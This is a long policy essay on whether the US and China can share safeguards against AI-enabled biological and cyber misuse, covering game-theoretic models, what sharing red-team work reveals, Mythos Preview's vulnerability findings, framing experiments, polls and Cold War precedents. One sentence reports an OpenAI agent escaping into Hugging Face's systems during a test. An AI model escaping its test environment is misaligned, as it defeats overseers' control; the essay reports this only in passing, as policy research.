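The same logic applies to keeping a model off the market. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* points out that if only one of the two countries locks down its strongest systems, terrorists and criminals could get equivalent ones from the other. A single permissive release can also spread widely. On Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, roughly 70% of derivative models (altered versions of someone else's model) now build on Chinese ones, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's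 Version of It*. If a Chinese developer left dangerous material out of a base model's training data, many of those derivatives would lack it too.

A government in this position has a selfish reason to help the weakest link improve, even when it is a foreign competitor. Civil aviation and nuclear power, where China has built a remarkable safety record, offer precedents. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, described his research on both industries to the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. One company's accident damages the reputation of all the others, and Ding's initial hypothesis is that this gives international industry associations a strong incentive to raise the standards of weak performers. Firms share incident reports and safety data privately, and their peers press those with poor records to improve. He thinks this private shaming has worked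 better than publicity in these fields, because a badly run plant will not submit its figures if newspapers can print them.

It is less clear that AI companies share a reputation in this way. A plane crash may make passengers nervous about flying with any airline, but after an attack with a permissive model, a competitor with stricter safeguards could advertise them.

### Where the weakest-link model fails

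The example assumed equally capable models, but real models differ in capability. Suppose a strong model blocks 99% of harmful requests but gives an attacker a 50% chance of success when it does help. A weak model blocks only 60%, but its help leads to success 1% of the time. The strong model is then slightly more dangerous despite being stricter, because a harmful request to it leads to a successful attack 0.5% of the time, compared with 0.4% for the weak model.

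A national lead has some protective value, because American safeguards matter most while American models are well ahead. But the lead is short. In estimates that Geopolitechs collected in spring 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the best American models, and the research group Epoch AI put the average Chinese lag at about seven months. On those figures, an American safeguard that China does not match protects the world for seven or eight months, which would be long enough to repair a good deal of software if the people responsible used the time.

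Other defences work even if other countries' safeguards are weak. A hospital that buys offline backups and round-the-clock monitoring protects its own patients, whatever Washington and Beijing do. Attackers may then move on to a hospital that could not afford these defences. International help would be most useful here as money or equipment, which a US-China agreement on models would not supply.

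Economists call finding software flaws a best-shot good, because the level provided depends on the most successful contributor. If one skilled team finds a flaw and the software's maker repairs it, every user can install the repair, even if other teams contributed little or nothing. One capable country can therefore provide much of this good alone.

### What a rival learns from shared safety work

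Even when both sides want a safeguard, sharing the work behind it may help a rival build better models or weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines this danger in four areas of technical work where governments or researchers were already cooperating or had been urged to. For each area, it considers whether cooperation could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give someone an opportunity for sabotage or misuse.

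| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Opens the way to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (checking claims about AI systems) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols (agreed procedures and definitions) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure (shared computers and software tools) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
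| Evaluations (tests of what models can do) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are the safest to share because they mostly contain what everyone already knows. One example is a common definition of an "AI incident", with rules on which incidents to report and to whom. Bucknall and colleagues see the main danger as political, since states and companies have often used international standards to promote their own interests.

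Verification means confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. The parties can agree beforehand on what an inspector may learn. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. An inspector in a data centre might still notice how its security works, and a rival who helps design a verification tool might hide a flaw in it that lets cheating go undetected. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find the flaws.

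Evaluations are riskier to share because a good test has to draw out a model's full abilities. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which improved performance on many tasks. The instruction was useful to testers, and some developers then built it into their products. A test for biological or cyber abilities also requires expert knowledge of weapons or networks.

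None of the sixteen ratings is higher than moderate, but they are based on specialists' considered opinions rather than an experiment. Bucknall and colleagues did not try to estimate the benefits of cooperation, so the safest area may not be the most useful. For example, two governments could agree on a definition of an incident without making any hospital safer. From the logic of the two payoff tables, I think verification has the better claim to priority because it reveals fairly little and reduces the doubt that blocks cooperation in an assurance game.

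Whether rivals can gain by sharing a safeguard depends heavily on how easily they can separate safety knowledge from other knowledge. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues, drawing on Ding's research, note that early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Ding argues that AI safety data is hard to separate from development data. For instance, a full record of how testers made a model misbehave also shows what the model can do and how to make it do so.

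Before the May summit, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, one of Bucknall's co-authors, drew a practical line between what the US and China should share and what they should withhold. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), he proposes that they compare how they organise red teams, the groups that try to make a model misbehave before release. He says they should not explain how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data, or share the specialist knowledge that developers feed into models in fields like biology. He also wants AI companies to advise the US government so that officials do not accidentally give away secrets.

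RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) similarly considers non-technical subjects, such as risk-management frameworks and "red lines" for dangerous behaviour, less risky. It adds that even some of these could have a "seatbelt-and-brakes" effect, in which better safety lets a rival develop and deploy AI faster. That is a drawback under the national framing, but someone worried about gangs would mostly welcome better safety in a rival's AI.

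Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese experts worry about leaks in the other direction, fearing that joint testing could be used to spy on Chinese AI companies. It also reports that any deep inspection of a model's inner workings would probably be unacceptable. Without inspection, however, promises are hard to verify. The fear of spying has some basis. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former US officials recommended safety talks partly because they offer insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities.

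### The safeguards one by one

The same question applies to each misuse safeguard. The answers below are inferences from these arguments, on the assumption that governments share only what they need to.

| Safeguard | What rivals could usefully share | What a rival could gain from sharing too much |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of dangerous training material | Broad categories to leave out | A detailed list would be a reading list for a weapons programme |
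| Delayed or limited release | The test results that trigger a delay, and its length | Time to catch up, if it does not delay its own models |
| Checks on users | Typical signs of a suspicious account | Customers' data, and hints on how its own hackers were caught |
| Refusals and filters | Kinds of request to refuse | Prompts that defeat the filter |
| Screening of DNA orders | Standards for checking orders and buyers | Pointers to little-known dangerous sequences |
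| Finding and repairing software flaws | Repairs, once they are ready | Ways into networks that nobody has yet repaired |
| Incident warnings | The time, type and likely spread of an incident | Evidence of what the other side's systems can do |

In nearly every row, the rule is safer to share than the evidence behind it. Chan, for example, proposes exchanging limited information about attempted misuse, including examples of prompts and outputs. Real examples would help companies recognise an attacker's tactics, but a prompt that worked against one model may work against another. Companies could reduce this risk by sharing failed attempts instead, or by fixing the weakness before they share the prompt.

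Agreement on the rules themselves looks possible. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries in their original languages and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk it tracked except privacy. But the documents were collected in April 2024, and much of the American material came from President Biden's executive order, which the Trump administration has since rescinded.

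Of the safeguards in the table, delay probably has the largest *b*, the loss from acting alone. Geopolitechs notes that if Washington reviews its strongest models before release, Chinese developers gain time to catch up, so American officials have a reason to want Beijing to impose a similar review.

### Why biology and cyber differ

States have renounced biological weapons by treaty, so a government that makes it harder for AI users to build one gives up nothing it says it wants. Suspicion remains because vaccine research and weapons research can use the same pathogens and methods, but Washington and Beijing have the same declared interests on this issue.

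The United States and China do not gain by sharing safeguards against cyber misuse, because they routinely hack each other and the ability that threatens their hospitals also serves their intelligence agencies. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, describes American officials who suspect that Chinese entities could use advanced US models against critical infrastructure, and Chinese leaders with parallel fears about the United States. Both governments have responded by moving to restrict access to their strongest models. Each can do this for its own protection without an agreement.

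Suppose that, in the assurance game, requiring a safeguard also weakens a government's own hacking ability, a loss worth 1.5 points. Mutual cooperation is then worth 2.5 points instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from cheating but more than the 2 from both skipping the safeguard. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, even though both governments fear criminals as much as before.

Some cyber safeguards restrict a government's own operations little or not at all. A rule that public models must refuse to help with break-ins still lets a government use an unrestricted version itself. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University suggests that the two governments could name protected categories of critical infrastructure and explore voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. Declaring hospitals off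 limits would restrict an intelligence agency far less than declaring government ministries off limits.

A software maker can often fix a flaw within days of hearing about it, but nobody can fix the human body's vulnerability to a new pathogen that quickly. Rivals can therefore share the details of a software flaw once the fix is out, while the details of a biological vulnerability may stay dangerous for years. This makes it better for them to share finished fixes in cyber and common rules in biology.

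### Mythos Preview and the list of flaws

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, is a concrete example of the cyber problem. Singer writes that models including Mythos found flaws that experts had missed for decades. According to Geopolitechs, Mythos may also be able to turn flaws quickly into working attacks.

Suppose such a model finds a flaw in software that hospitals in many countries use. At first only the finder knows about the flaw, but anyone else who learned of it could use it to attack those hospitals. The finder tells the software's maker privately and keeps quiet for an agreed period, known as a disclosure window, while the maker prepares a repair. Once the repair is released, every hospital that installs it is safer, in China as much as in the United States. Hospitals that are slow to install it may be at greater risk for a while, because attackers can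 study the repair to find the flaw.

According to an Anthropic statement reported by Geopolitechs, most of the flaws that Mythos had found were still unpatched or inside a disclosure window in May 2026, so the company could not publish many details or release the model normally. Sharing the whole list with Beijing as a goodwill gesture would have given Chinese intelligence ways into American networks. A Chinese company that gave Washington a similar list would have created the same risk for China.

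Geopolitechs reports that Anthropic gave access to its own researchers, a handful of trusted partners and carefully vetted security researchers. It does not name the partners or mention any Chinese body among them. ABC News reports that Anthropic restricts access to its models in China generally. Official Chinese access therefore looks very unlikely, though not ruled out. MacCarthy notes that Chinese researchers use ordinary American models through foreign intermediaries. It is much harder to get onto a short list of vetted users that way.

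Chinese defenders could still benefit from repairs to software used both in China and elsewhere. But they had no say in which programs the partners examined first, and they could not use Mythos to examine software used mainly in China. A government that holds the humanity-wide framing would see this as a gap in everyone's defences, while one that holds the national framing might see it as an opportunity.

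Xiao proposes a system for reporting flaws between the United States and China, which would help but would have to overcome a good deal of suspicion. When China's national vulnerability database listed what it called a backdoor in Claude, Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. Xiao includes the episode among the reciprocal actions that could undermine the talks. Help can also come from China. She credits an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai with helping to contain an OpenAI agent that had escaped into Hugging Face's systems during a test.

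Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, estimated in spring 2026 that China might be only six to twelve months behind Mythos, so a Chinese equivalent could arrive between late 2026 and spring 2027. The United States and China could then each hold a list of flaws in software that both use. If either country reported a flaw to the software's maker, the fix would protect hospitals in both countries, but the reporting country's own hackers would lose a way in.

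## Experiments and polls on framing

Sears argues that national framing makes cooperation harder. If so, people who read about an AI danger in national terms should be less willing to work with a rival than people who read about it as a danger to humanity. Researchers can test this by giving randomly assigned groups different texts about the same danger and comparing their answers. Only one published experiment, from 2018, seems to have compared the two framings of AI directly.

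### The 2018 experiment

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 through the polling firm YouGov. All the participants first read that the United States and China were starting an "AI arms race", with billions of dollars going into surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and propaganda. A control group read nothing more. Everyone else read one of three messages:

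- **Stay ahead of China.** Some military and technology leaders want the government to invest much more in AI. A leaked memo by a US security official compares China's programme to the Manhattan Project.
- **Risks of an arms race.** Both countries may rush to deploy military AI that they cannot control, which could set off a rapid cyber and nuclear escalation. Elon Musk warns that competition for AI superiority is the likeliest cause of a third world war.
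- **One common humanity.** The text gives the same warning about uncontrolled military AI, but ends with the physicist Stephen Hawking. He says that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, or could benefit the world if people manage it properly.

Participants then gave their view of two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages, for example by agreeing on common safety standards. The percentages below come from the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*, which gives the full wording and answers.

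| Message | People | Agree with investing more in military AI | Agree with working hard to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 510 | 49.4% | 48.5% |
| Stay ahead of China | 505 | 47.8% | 45.9% |
| Risks of an arms race | 493 | 46.1% | 50.3% |
| One common humanity | 492 | 49.7% | 51.2% |

Only the arms-race message had a clear effect. It slightly reduced agreement with the first statement, on military investment, but did not clearly increase support for a deal with China. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), average agreement with military investment fell from about 0.61 to about 0.45, a small change that Zhang and Dafoe report as a 27% reduction. Neither the appeal to common humanity nor the call to stay ahead had a clear effect on either statement.

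This is weak evidence against humanity-wide framing, because the common-humanity message hardly used it. The message never described Chinese people as sharing the readers' danger. It differed from the arms-race message only in the closing quotation, so the experiment mostly compared a Musk quotation about world war with a Hawking quotation about civilisation. The one clear effect could also be luck. Three messages and two statements made six comparisons, and even if no message had any effect, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one comparison passing the usual statistical test.

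The groups were also too small to detect modest effects. With about 500 people in each, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is around 0.14 points on the five-point scale. Average support for cooperation was about 0.09 points lower among people given the call to stay ahead of China. Sears's theory predicts a drop, but this one was too small to distinguish from chance. Zhang and Dafoe call their survey's findings "more suggestive than conclusive".

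Answers to the two statements were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. Americans who wanted more military AI were about as likely as anyone else to want cooperation with China. Much of the public did not see the two policies as alternatives, although politicians present them that way.

The survey also asked how likely it was that the two countries could cooperate on five AI problems. Going by the published answers, Americans on average put the chance of cooperation on preventing AI cyberattacks at about 45%. The averages ranged from 40% for preventing intrusive surveillance to 48% for making AI safe and aligned with human values. Zhang and Dafoe did not ask about biological weapons made with AI.

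### Other evidence that messages change opinion

No direct replication seems to have appeared, but related studies suggest that talk of a foreign threat can change opinion. *Do External Threats Increase Bipartisanship in the United States* describes an experiment in which Americans saw real-world warnings about China's threat to their security. The warnings raised support for an assertive foreign policy among both Democrats and Republicans, regardless of the speaker's party. But someone can want an assertive foreign policy and still favour a shared safeguard, as Zhang and Dafoe's near-zero correlation suggests.

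An older poll by a political group, America's New Majority Project, is closer to the subject but much weaker in design. The group asked people whether they wanted the country to develop AI as quickly as possible, then asked again after they had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. The share in favour rose to 33%, apparently from about 19%. There was no control group, so the effect of the threat can't be separated from the effect of asking twice, and respondents could easily guess which answer was expected the second time.

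Chinese opinion also responds to what people have just read. In 2025 Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy surveyed 2,000 Chinese adults online for its *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025) and gave some of them news reports about trade with the United States. People who read no reports rated the United States 41 out of 100 on average, compared with 35 after negative reports, 48 after positive ones and 50 after neutral ones. Neutral reports raised ratings at least as much as positive ones, so tone cannot be the whole explanation. The experiment measured feelings just after reading and did not cover AI safeguards.

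### What people in seven countries prefer

The largest recent experiment on AI rules tested people's preferences, not the effect of framing. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents repeatedly chose between two invented proposals whose features varied at random, a method called conjoint design. Their choices let researchers estimate how much each feature raises or lowers the chance that people pick a proposal.

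Each participant compared nine pairs of proposals. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. Across all seven countries, aiming for safety rather than innovation made people about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal. Applying internationally rather than nationally made them only about 3 points more likely to choose it.

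People in five of the seven countries favoured international regulation, but Chinese participants preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two leading AI powers have more to lose by giving up national control. That explanation would fit the national framing, but the experiment did not test it.

The international preference also looks fragile. Each person saw three topics in random order, and the preference was about 2.8 points stronger on the third topic they saw than on the first, a difference almost as large as the overall effect. The topics were AI at work, in policing and in war, so the experiment did not directly test biology or hacking. The preference was strongest for war, where one country's choices most obviously affect others. That gives some reason to expect a similar result for engineered pandemics.

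The proposals specified only that rules would apply at the "international level", without naming partners or identifying who would check compliance. An American might have pictured an agreement with Britain and Germany. Support could have been quite different if the proposals had named China or required American companies to hold back a model.

Lundgren and Tallberg also come closest to showing whether people whose loyalty extends beyond their nation are more likely to support cooperation. Before presenting the choices, they asked respondents whether their country should work with others on global problems even if this reduced its sovereignty. Those who agreed had a stronger preference for international AI rules. But people can support international cooperation for selfish reasons, and the two answers are so similar that one may just restate the other. To show that identifying with humanity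 causes cooperation, a laboratory experiment would have to strengthen that identity in some participants and then let them share real money with strangers abroad.

### How the question changes the answer

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, but fewer than half feel strongly about it. Polls seem to disagree about how much the public wants to win the AI race, largely because they offer different answer choices. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found in June that 43% of 3,488 adults considered it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in developing AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reported that 72% rated American leadership at least 6 out of 10. Another 34% in the Pew survey chose "somewhat important", which brings Pew's total to 77%, close to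 RAND's.

Opinions vary widely by party and age. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats called AI leadership extremely or very important, as did 56% of people aged 65 and over and 26% of those under 30. The public also sees the race differently from most specialists. While 36% thought China was ahead, 12% thought the United States was, and a third were not sure.

When pollsters make people choose between speed and safety in AI development, most choose safety. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) describes a Gallup survey in which 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9% preferred speed. That question did not mention China, which might have made the choice too easy. But *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026)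 reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters still chose stricter rules in April 2026 when the question said that the United States might lose its lead to China. A year earlier, the same polling firm had found majorities both for stricter rules and for slowing China's AI development.

Support for stricter rules at home does not necessarily mean support for an agreement with Beijing. The state-run China Daily (2025) reports that in the Chicago Council's July 2025 survey, 53% of Americans favoured friendly cooperation and engagement with China in general, while 44% preferred to limit its power. Beijing Review, also state-run, reports that support for cooperation had risen from 40% in 2024, mainly among Democrats and independents. Both outlets had an obvious reason to publicise the result. The same survey found that half of Americans still saw China's rise as a critical threat.

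People can also support an agreement while doubting that the other side would keep it. In the poll by America's New Majority Project, 74% did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement limiting AI. In the assurance game described earlier, these people put a low value on *p*, the chance that China will do its part. An appeal to common humanity would not address their main objection, but proof of compliance might win some of them over.

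People may favour a treaty more after hearing the case for and against it. In *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) gave 1,202 adults briefings and opposing arguments on several proposals for AI rules. Afterwards, 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats wanted the United States to work towards an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons. This proposal also concerns military AI, but the parties differed by only two points on it, compared with 20 points on AI leadership in Pew's survey.

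### Chinese views of the United States and of AI

Most Chinese people distrust the United States but still think the two countries have interests in common. Zeller, Sexton and Liu (2026), in *Threat and Opportunity*, surveyed 2,506 adults between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 73% agreed that the United States posed a threat to China's national security, up from 61% in a smaller survey the previous summer. But 71% saw common interests in global security, 68% in technological innovation and 53% in public health.

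Fewer Chinese respondents saw a common interest in dealing with disease than in the areas where the rivalry is fiercest, although Western diplomats often treat disease as an easy subject for cooperation. The Tsinghua centre's survey likewise found that people saw less room for cooperation on public health and climate change than on trade. An agreement on biological misuse might therefore be more popular in China if it were presented as a security measure rather than a health measure.

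The Tsinghua survey also asked respondents to rate how threatening various dangers were to China, on a scale of 1 to 5. Strategic competition with the United States had the highest average, 3.60. The use of AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields averaged 3.05, and uncontrolled superhuman AI averaged 2.86. Respondents therefore saw competition with the United States as a greater threat than AI, the pattern that Sears thought leads great powers to fail. But the survey did not specify who would misuse AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields, so some respondents may have been thinking of American weapons rather than terrorists.

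People can favour cooperation on AI without believing that it threatens humanity's survival. Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI* found that surveyed students at elite Chinese universities rated AI the least likely of several possible causes of human extinction, below pandemics and nuclear war. They still leaned towards thinking that safe AI requires cooperation between China and the United States. About a quarter thought AI would develop safely whatever the two countries did.

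### From public opinion to government policy

The respondents will not negotiate an agreement, and leaders can ignore them. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach, which emphasises innovation and leaves much to companies, is the furthest from what the public wants, including the American public. If voters' preference for safety has not determined domestic policy, their milder preference about international cooperation is unlikely to determine foreign policy.

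Public opinion also affects the American and Chinese governments differently. American voters can vote a president's party out of office, and a formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, so a hostile public could block one. Technical guidelines or a hotline between officials need no such vote. Chinese leaders do not face competitive national elections. They also strongly influence the news on which people base their opinions, and some respondents may give the answer they consider safe, so a Chinese poll may partly measure the government's own message.

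Chinese leaders may still have reason to care about public opinion. In the Tsinghua survey, 85% of respondents supported retaliation against American tariffs, and their most common reason was national dignity. A safeguard that looked like a concession to Washington could embarrass Chinese leaders, and they could also cite public anger as an excuse to refuse it. They would find it easier to accept an arrangement that visibly bound both sides.

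### The missing experiment

No experiment described here tested whether framing changes support for a shared safeguard against biological or cyber misuse. A good experiment would give everyone the same facts from the same speaker about the same danger, such as a gang using a downloaded model to attack hospitals, and vary only the reason for acting. One group would read that the safeguard protects their own country, another that it protects all people, and a third that their country and a rival both gain from it even if they remain rivals. A control group would read no argument.

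The questions should name a specific measure and what the country would give up by adopting it. "Should our country delay the release of its strongest open-weight models by two months, if China does the same?" is much harder to agree to casually than a question about cooperation in general. Researchers could ask the equivalent question about DNA screening, where a country gives up little by acting alone, to see whether framing matters more when the sacrifice is larger.

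Experiments should also vary whether participants are told that the other country has adopted the safeguard, as confirmed by inspectors, has only promised to adopt it, or has refused. If support depended heavily on this and hardly at all on the framing, governments would do better to work on verification than on wording.

Such a study would need more people than Zhang and Dafoe had. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 points on their scale would require about 2,000 people per message, or 8,000 per country. That is feasible, since Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed more than 14,000 in all.

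Researchers could also test how people in China respond to American language about AI. Some participants would read a US official calling for American dominance in AI, and others would read the same official calling for protection for everyone. All would then say whether China should restrict its own models. This would check a complaint Samm Sacks heard in Shanghai, that American talk of a race hinders Chinese advocates of guardrails. Officials, military officers and AI company staff would be the most informative participants, but few of them, especially in China, are likely to be free to answer.

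## Earlier cooperation between rivals on disease, weapons and hacking

History can show whether governments keep an agreement once it requires them to give something up, which surveys cannot. Sears used historical cases to explain when great powers act together. A government that fears cheating also needs to know what its rival did after signing earlier agreements.

The table compares six cases. Some involve the United States and the Soviet Union, others China.

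| Case | How leaders framed it | What each side gave up | How anyone could check | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox eradication, 1958–80 | Common humanity abroad, self-interest at home | Vaccine, money and credit | Count the cases | The disease disappeared |
| Biological Weapons Convention, signed 1972 | For the sake of all mankind | A type of weapon | No inspections | Moscow ran a secret programme |
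| Locks for nuclear weapons, early 1960s | Preventing an accidental war | A simple American design | No checks | The US lost little by sharing it |
| US-China cyber pledge, 2015 | Fair commercial competition | China: stolen trade secrets. US: threatened sanctions | Reports by security firms | Detected break-ins fell, then the US alleged breaches |
| Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, 2021 | Scientists' duty to society | Very little | No checks | A voluntary code |
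| Phase-out of the gas CFC-11 in China | Protecting the ozone layer for everyone | A cheap industrial chemical | Air samples taken abroad | Some factories cheated, then emissions fell |

### Smallpox: a shared success

In May 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, asked the World Health Organization (WHO) to eradicate smallpox worldwide. The most common form of the disease killed about a third of its victims. The historian Manela recounts in *A Pox on Your Narrative* that Zhdanov made a practical argument. The Soviet Union had eliminated its own smallpox by 1936 but still had hundreds of cases a year because people brought the disease in from countries such as Iran and Afghanistan. Even countries far from any outbreak had to keep vaccinating, and one worldwide campaign would cost less than continuing these national programmes indefinitely.

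The United States at first showed little interest in the smallpox proposal, which it saw as a bid for influence. It was paying for a WHO campaign against malaria, in which the Soviets had no part. For several years the smallpox programme had a budget of $100,000 to $200,000 and one medical officer in Geneva. *Re-assessing the Foundations* (Bhattacharya and Campani, 2020) describes intense diplomatic bargaining even over the programme's launch.

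President Lyndon Johnson began supporting smallpox eradication in 1965. The malaria campaign was failing because mosquitoes had become resistant to the insecticide DDT, and the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in poorer countries. Supporting smallpox eradication was a cheap way to look generous. CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication* adds that both superpowers wanted to stop imported cases. Cold War rivalry thus helped to rescue the smallpox campaign after delaying it for seven years.

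American officials used both framings. Abroad, Johnson declared that every country was in danger until smallpox had disappeared everywhere, much the same point Xue Lan made about AI in Washington six decades later. At home, one official set aside "all soft-spoken questions of humanity and brotherhood" and argued from "hard-headed self-interest" that disease and poverty bred communism. National framing did not prevent cooperation here, and it probably helped win over Americans who would have distrusted a joint project with Moscow. This is evidence against the strongest version of Sears's argument.

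Each side contributed what it could most easily provide. The Soviet Union supplied nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly two billion doses of vaccine. The United States gave $25 million directly to the $98 million programme and was the leading donor to the international bodies that paid about a third of the total. The Soviet Union had proposed the programme but had to accept an American, Donald Henderson, as its head. It protested at first, but a Soviet health official later told Henderson that they had "checked you out" and would support him fully.

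Neither government had to take the other's word for the results, because almost everyone who caught smallpox developed a visible rash and survivors usually carried scars. Laboratories in Moscow and Atlanta shared the analysis of field samples. When some Soviet vaccine was of poor quality, Henderson settled the matter privately to spare Moscow embarrassment. Smallpox was gone by the end of 1977, and WHO certified its eradication in 1980.

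Manela thinks the programme also benefited because leaders gave it little attention once they had approved it, so mid-level health officials could work together without much political interference. WHO could take credit that neither superpower would have conceded to the other. AI safeguards get much more attention, because presidents discuss them at summits and companies worth trillions of dollars have a stake in them. Rivals can also unite more easily against a virus than against a criminal gang, because a government may have a use for the gang but not for the virus.

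### The Biological Weapons Convention: a promise without inspection

The Soviet Union helped to eradicate one disease while preparing to spread others. President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969, and Britain proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons everywhere. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the British draft also banned research on such weapons and provided for on-site verification. American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. The two countries signed the resulting Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and its preamble says they acted "for the sake of all mankind".

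A few months earlier, at the end of 1971, the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest such programme ever undertaken. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, some run by a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven or eight plants were ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order to prepare for a major war. The available bombers could not have carried these agents to any part of the United States except Alaska, so the likely targets were Europe and China.

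The treaty required much more of Moscow than of Washington, which had already given up its weapons and lost nothing more by signing. Moscow would have had to close a programme that dated from 1928, and a secret arsenal becomes more valuable when an opponent has disarmed. In terms of the earlier payoff tables, some Soviet officials were in a prisoner's dilemma. Without inspectors, they also had little reason to expect to be caught.

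American deception may have made matters worse. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed false information about chemical and biological weapons to Soviet intelligence. After 1969 a double agent told Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its biological programme. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and his co-author Raymond Zilinskas thought the deception might have led to a huge expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. Leitenberg later testified that, judging by his interviews with Soviet officials and scientists, it did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. Both could be true, since false reports can lead a country to expand a programme it had already decided to pursue for other reasons.

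The programme came to light when the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain in October 1989, not through a treaty mechanism. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister up to fifteen times to shut it down. Gorbachev knew about the programme and denied it, while his military officials lied about it to him and the Politburo. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed and promised to abolish it, but left the officials who had run it in place. Russia agreed that September to open its military biological facilities, then let the talks on access drag on until they ended in 1996.

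American and European programmes gained access to Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites by paying to convert them to civilian work. This worked better than Western demands. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014. The treaty still has no formal system for checking compliance, as the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* notes.

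Smallpox eradication and the convention involved the same governments in the same decades, and some of the same people. Sandakhchiev, in *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks*, recalls that the two countries suspected each other of turning smallpox research into weapons even as they worked together. He was well placed to know, because he directed Vector, a Siberian virus laboratory that had belonged to the Soviet weapons programme. Zhdanov may also have been involved in both disease control and weapons work. WordDisk's *Viktor Zhdanov* links him to a scientific council whose tasks included directing the weapons programme, but the page is a copy of a Wikipedia biography, so it is only a lead.

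Moscow kept its word on smallpox, where success was visible and it gave up no military advantage. It broke its word on biological weapons, where cheating was tempting and hard to detect. Both commitments were described in terms of humanity as a whole, so it makes little sense to ask whether a government is sincere in general. Inspections might not have uncovered the whole Soviet weapons programme, since a vaccine plant can look much like a weapons plant, but they would have made the programme harder and riskier to hide.

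This also weakens a point in favour of humanity-wide framing. On Futerman's reading, Sears's thesis counts biological weapons as at least a partial success. That is fair if success means that the great powers agreed on a ban, but the convention failed for at least two decades by the stricter test of whether both stopped making the weapons.

### Locks for nuclear weapons

The United States shared permissive action links, the devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, without asking to inspect Soviet weapons in return. Requiring a code from Moscow before a Soviet officer could fire made Americans safer. Inspections were unnecessary because Soviet leaders had their own reasons to want that control, and cheating would have left their own weapons easier to misuse.

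The United States was more selective about sharing later and more complex technology. In *Keep your enemies safer*, Ding (2024) contrasts American help to Russia from the mid-1990s with the decision to withhold comparable technology from China in the same decade. He argues that scientists can explain a complex safety device without giving away secrets only if they have already worked closely together. American and Soviet scientists had a long history of such work. In 1988, for example, each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Bucknall and colleagues credit this Joint Verification Experiment with helping to advance arms-control agreements.

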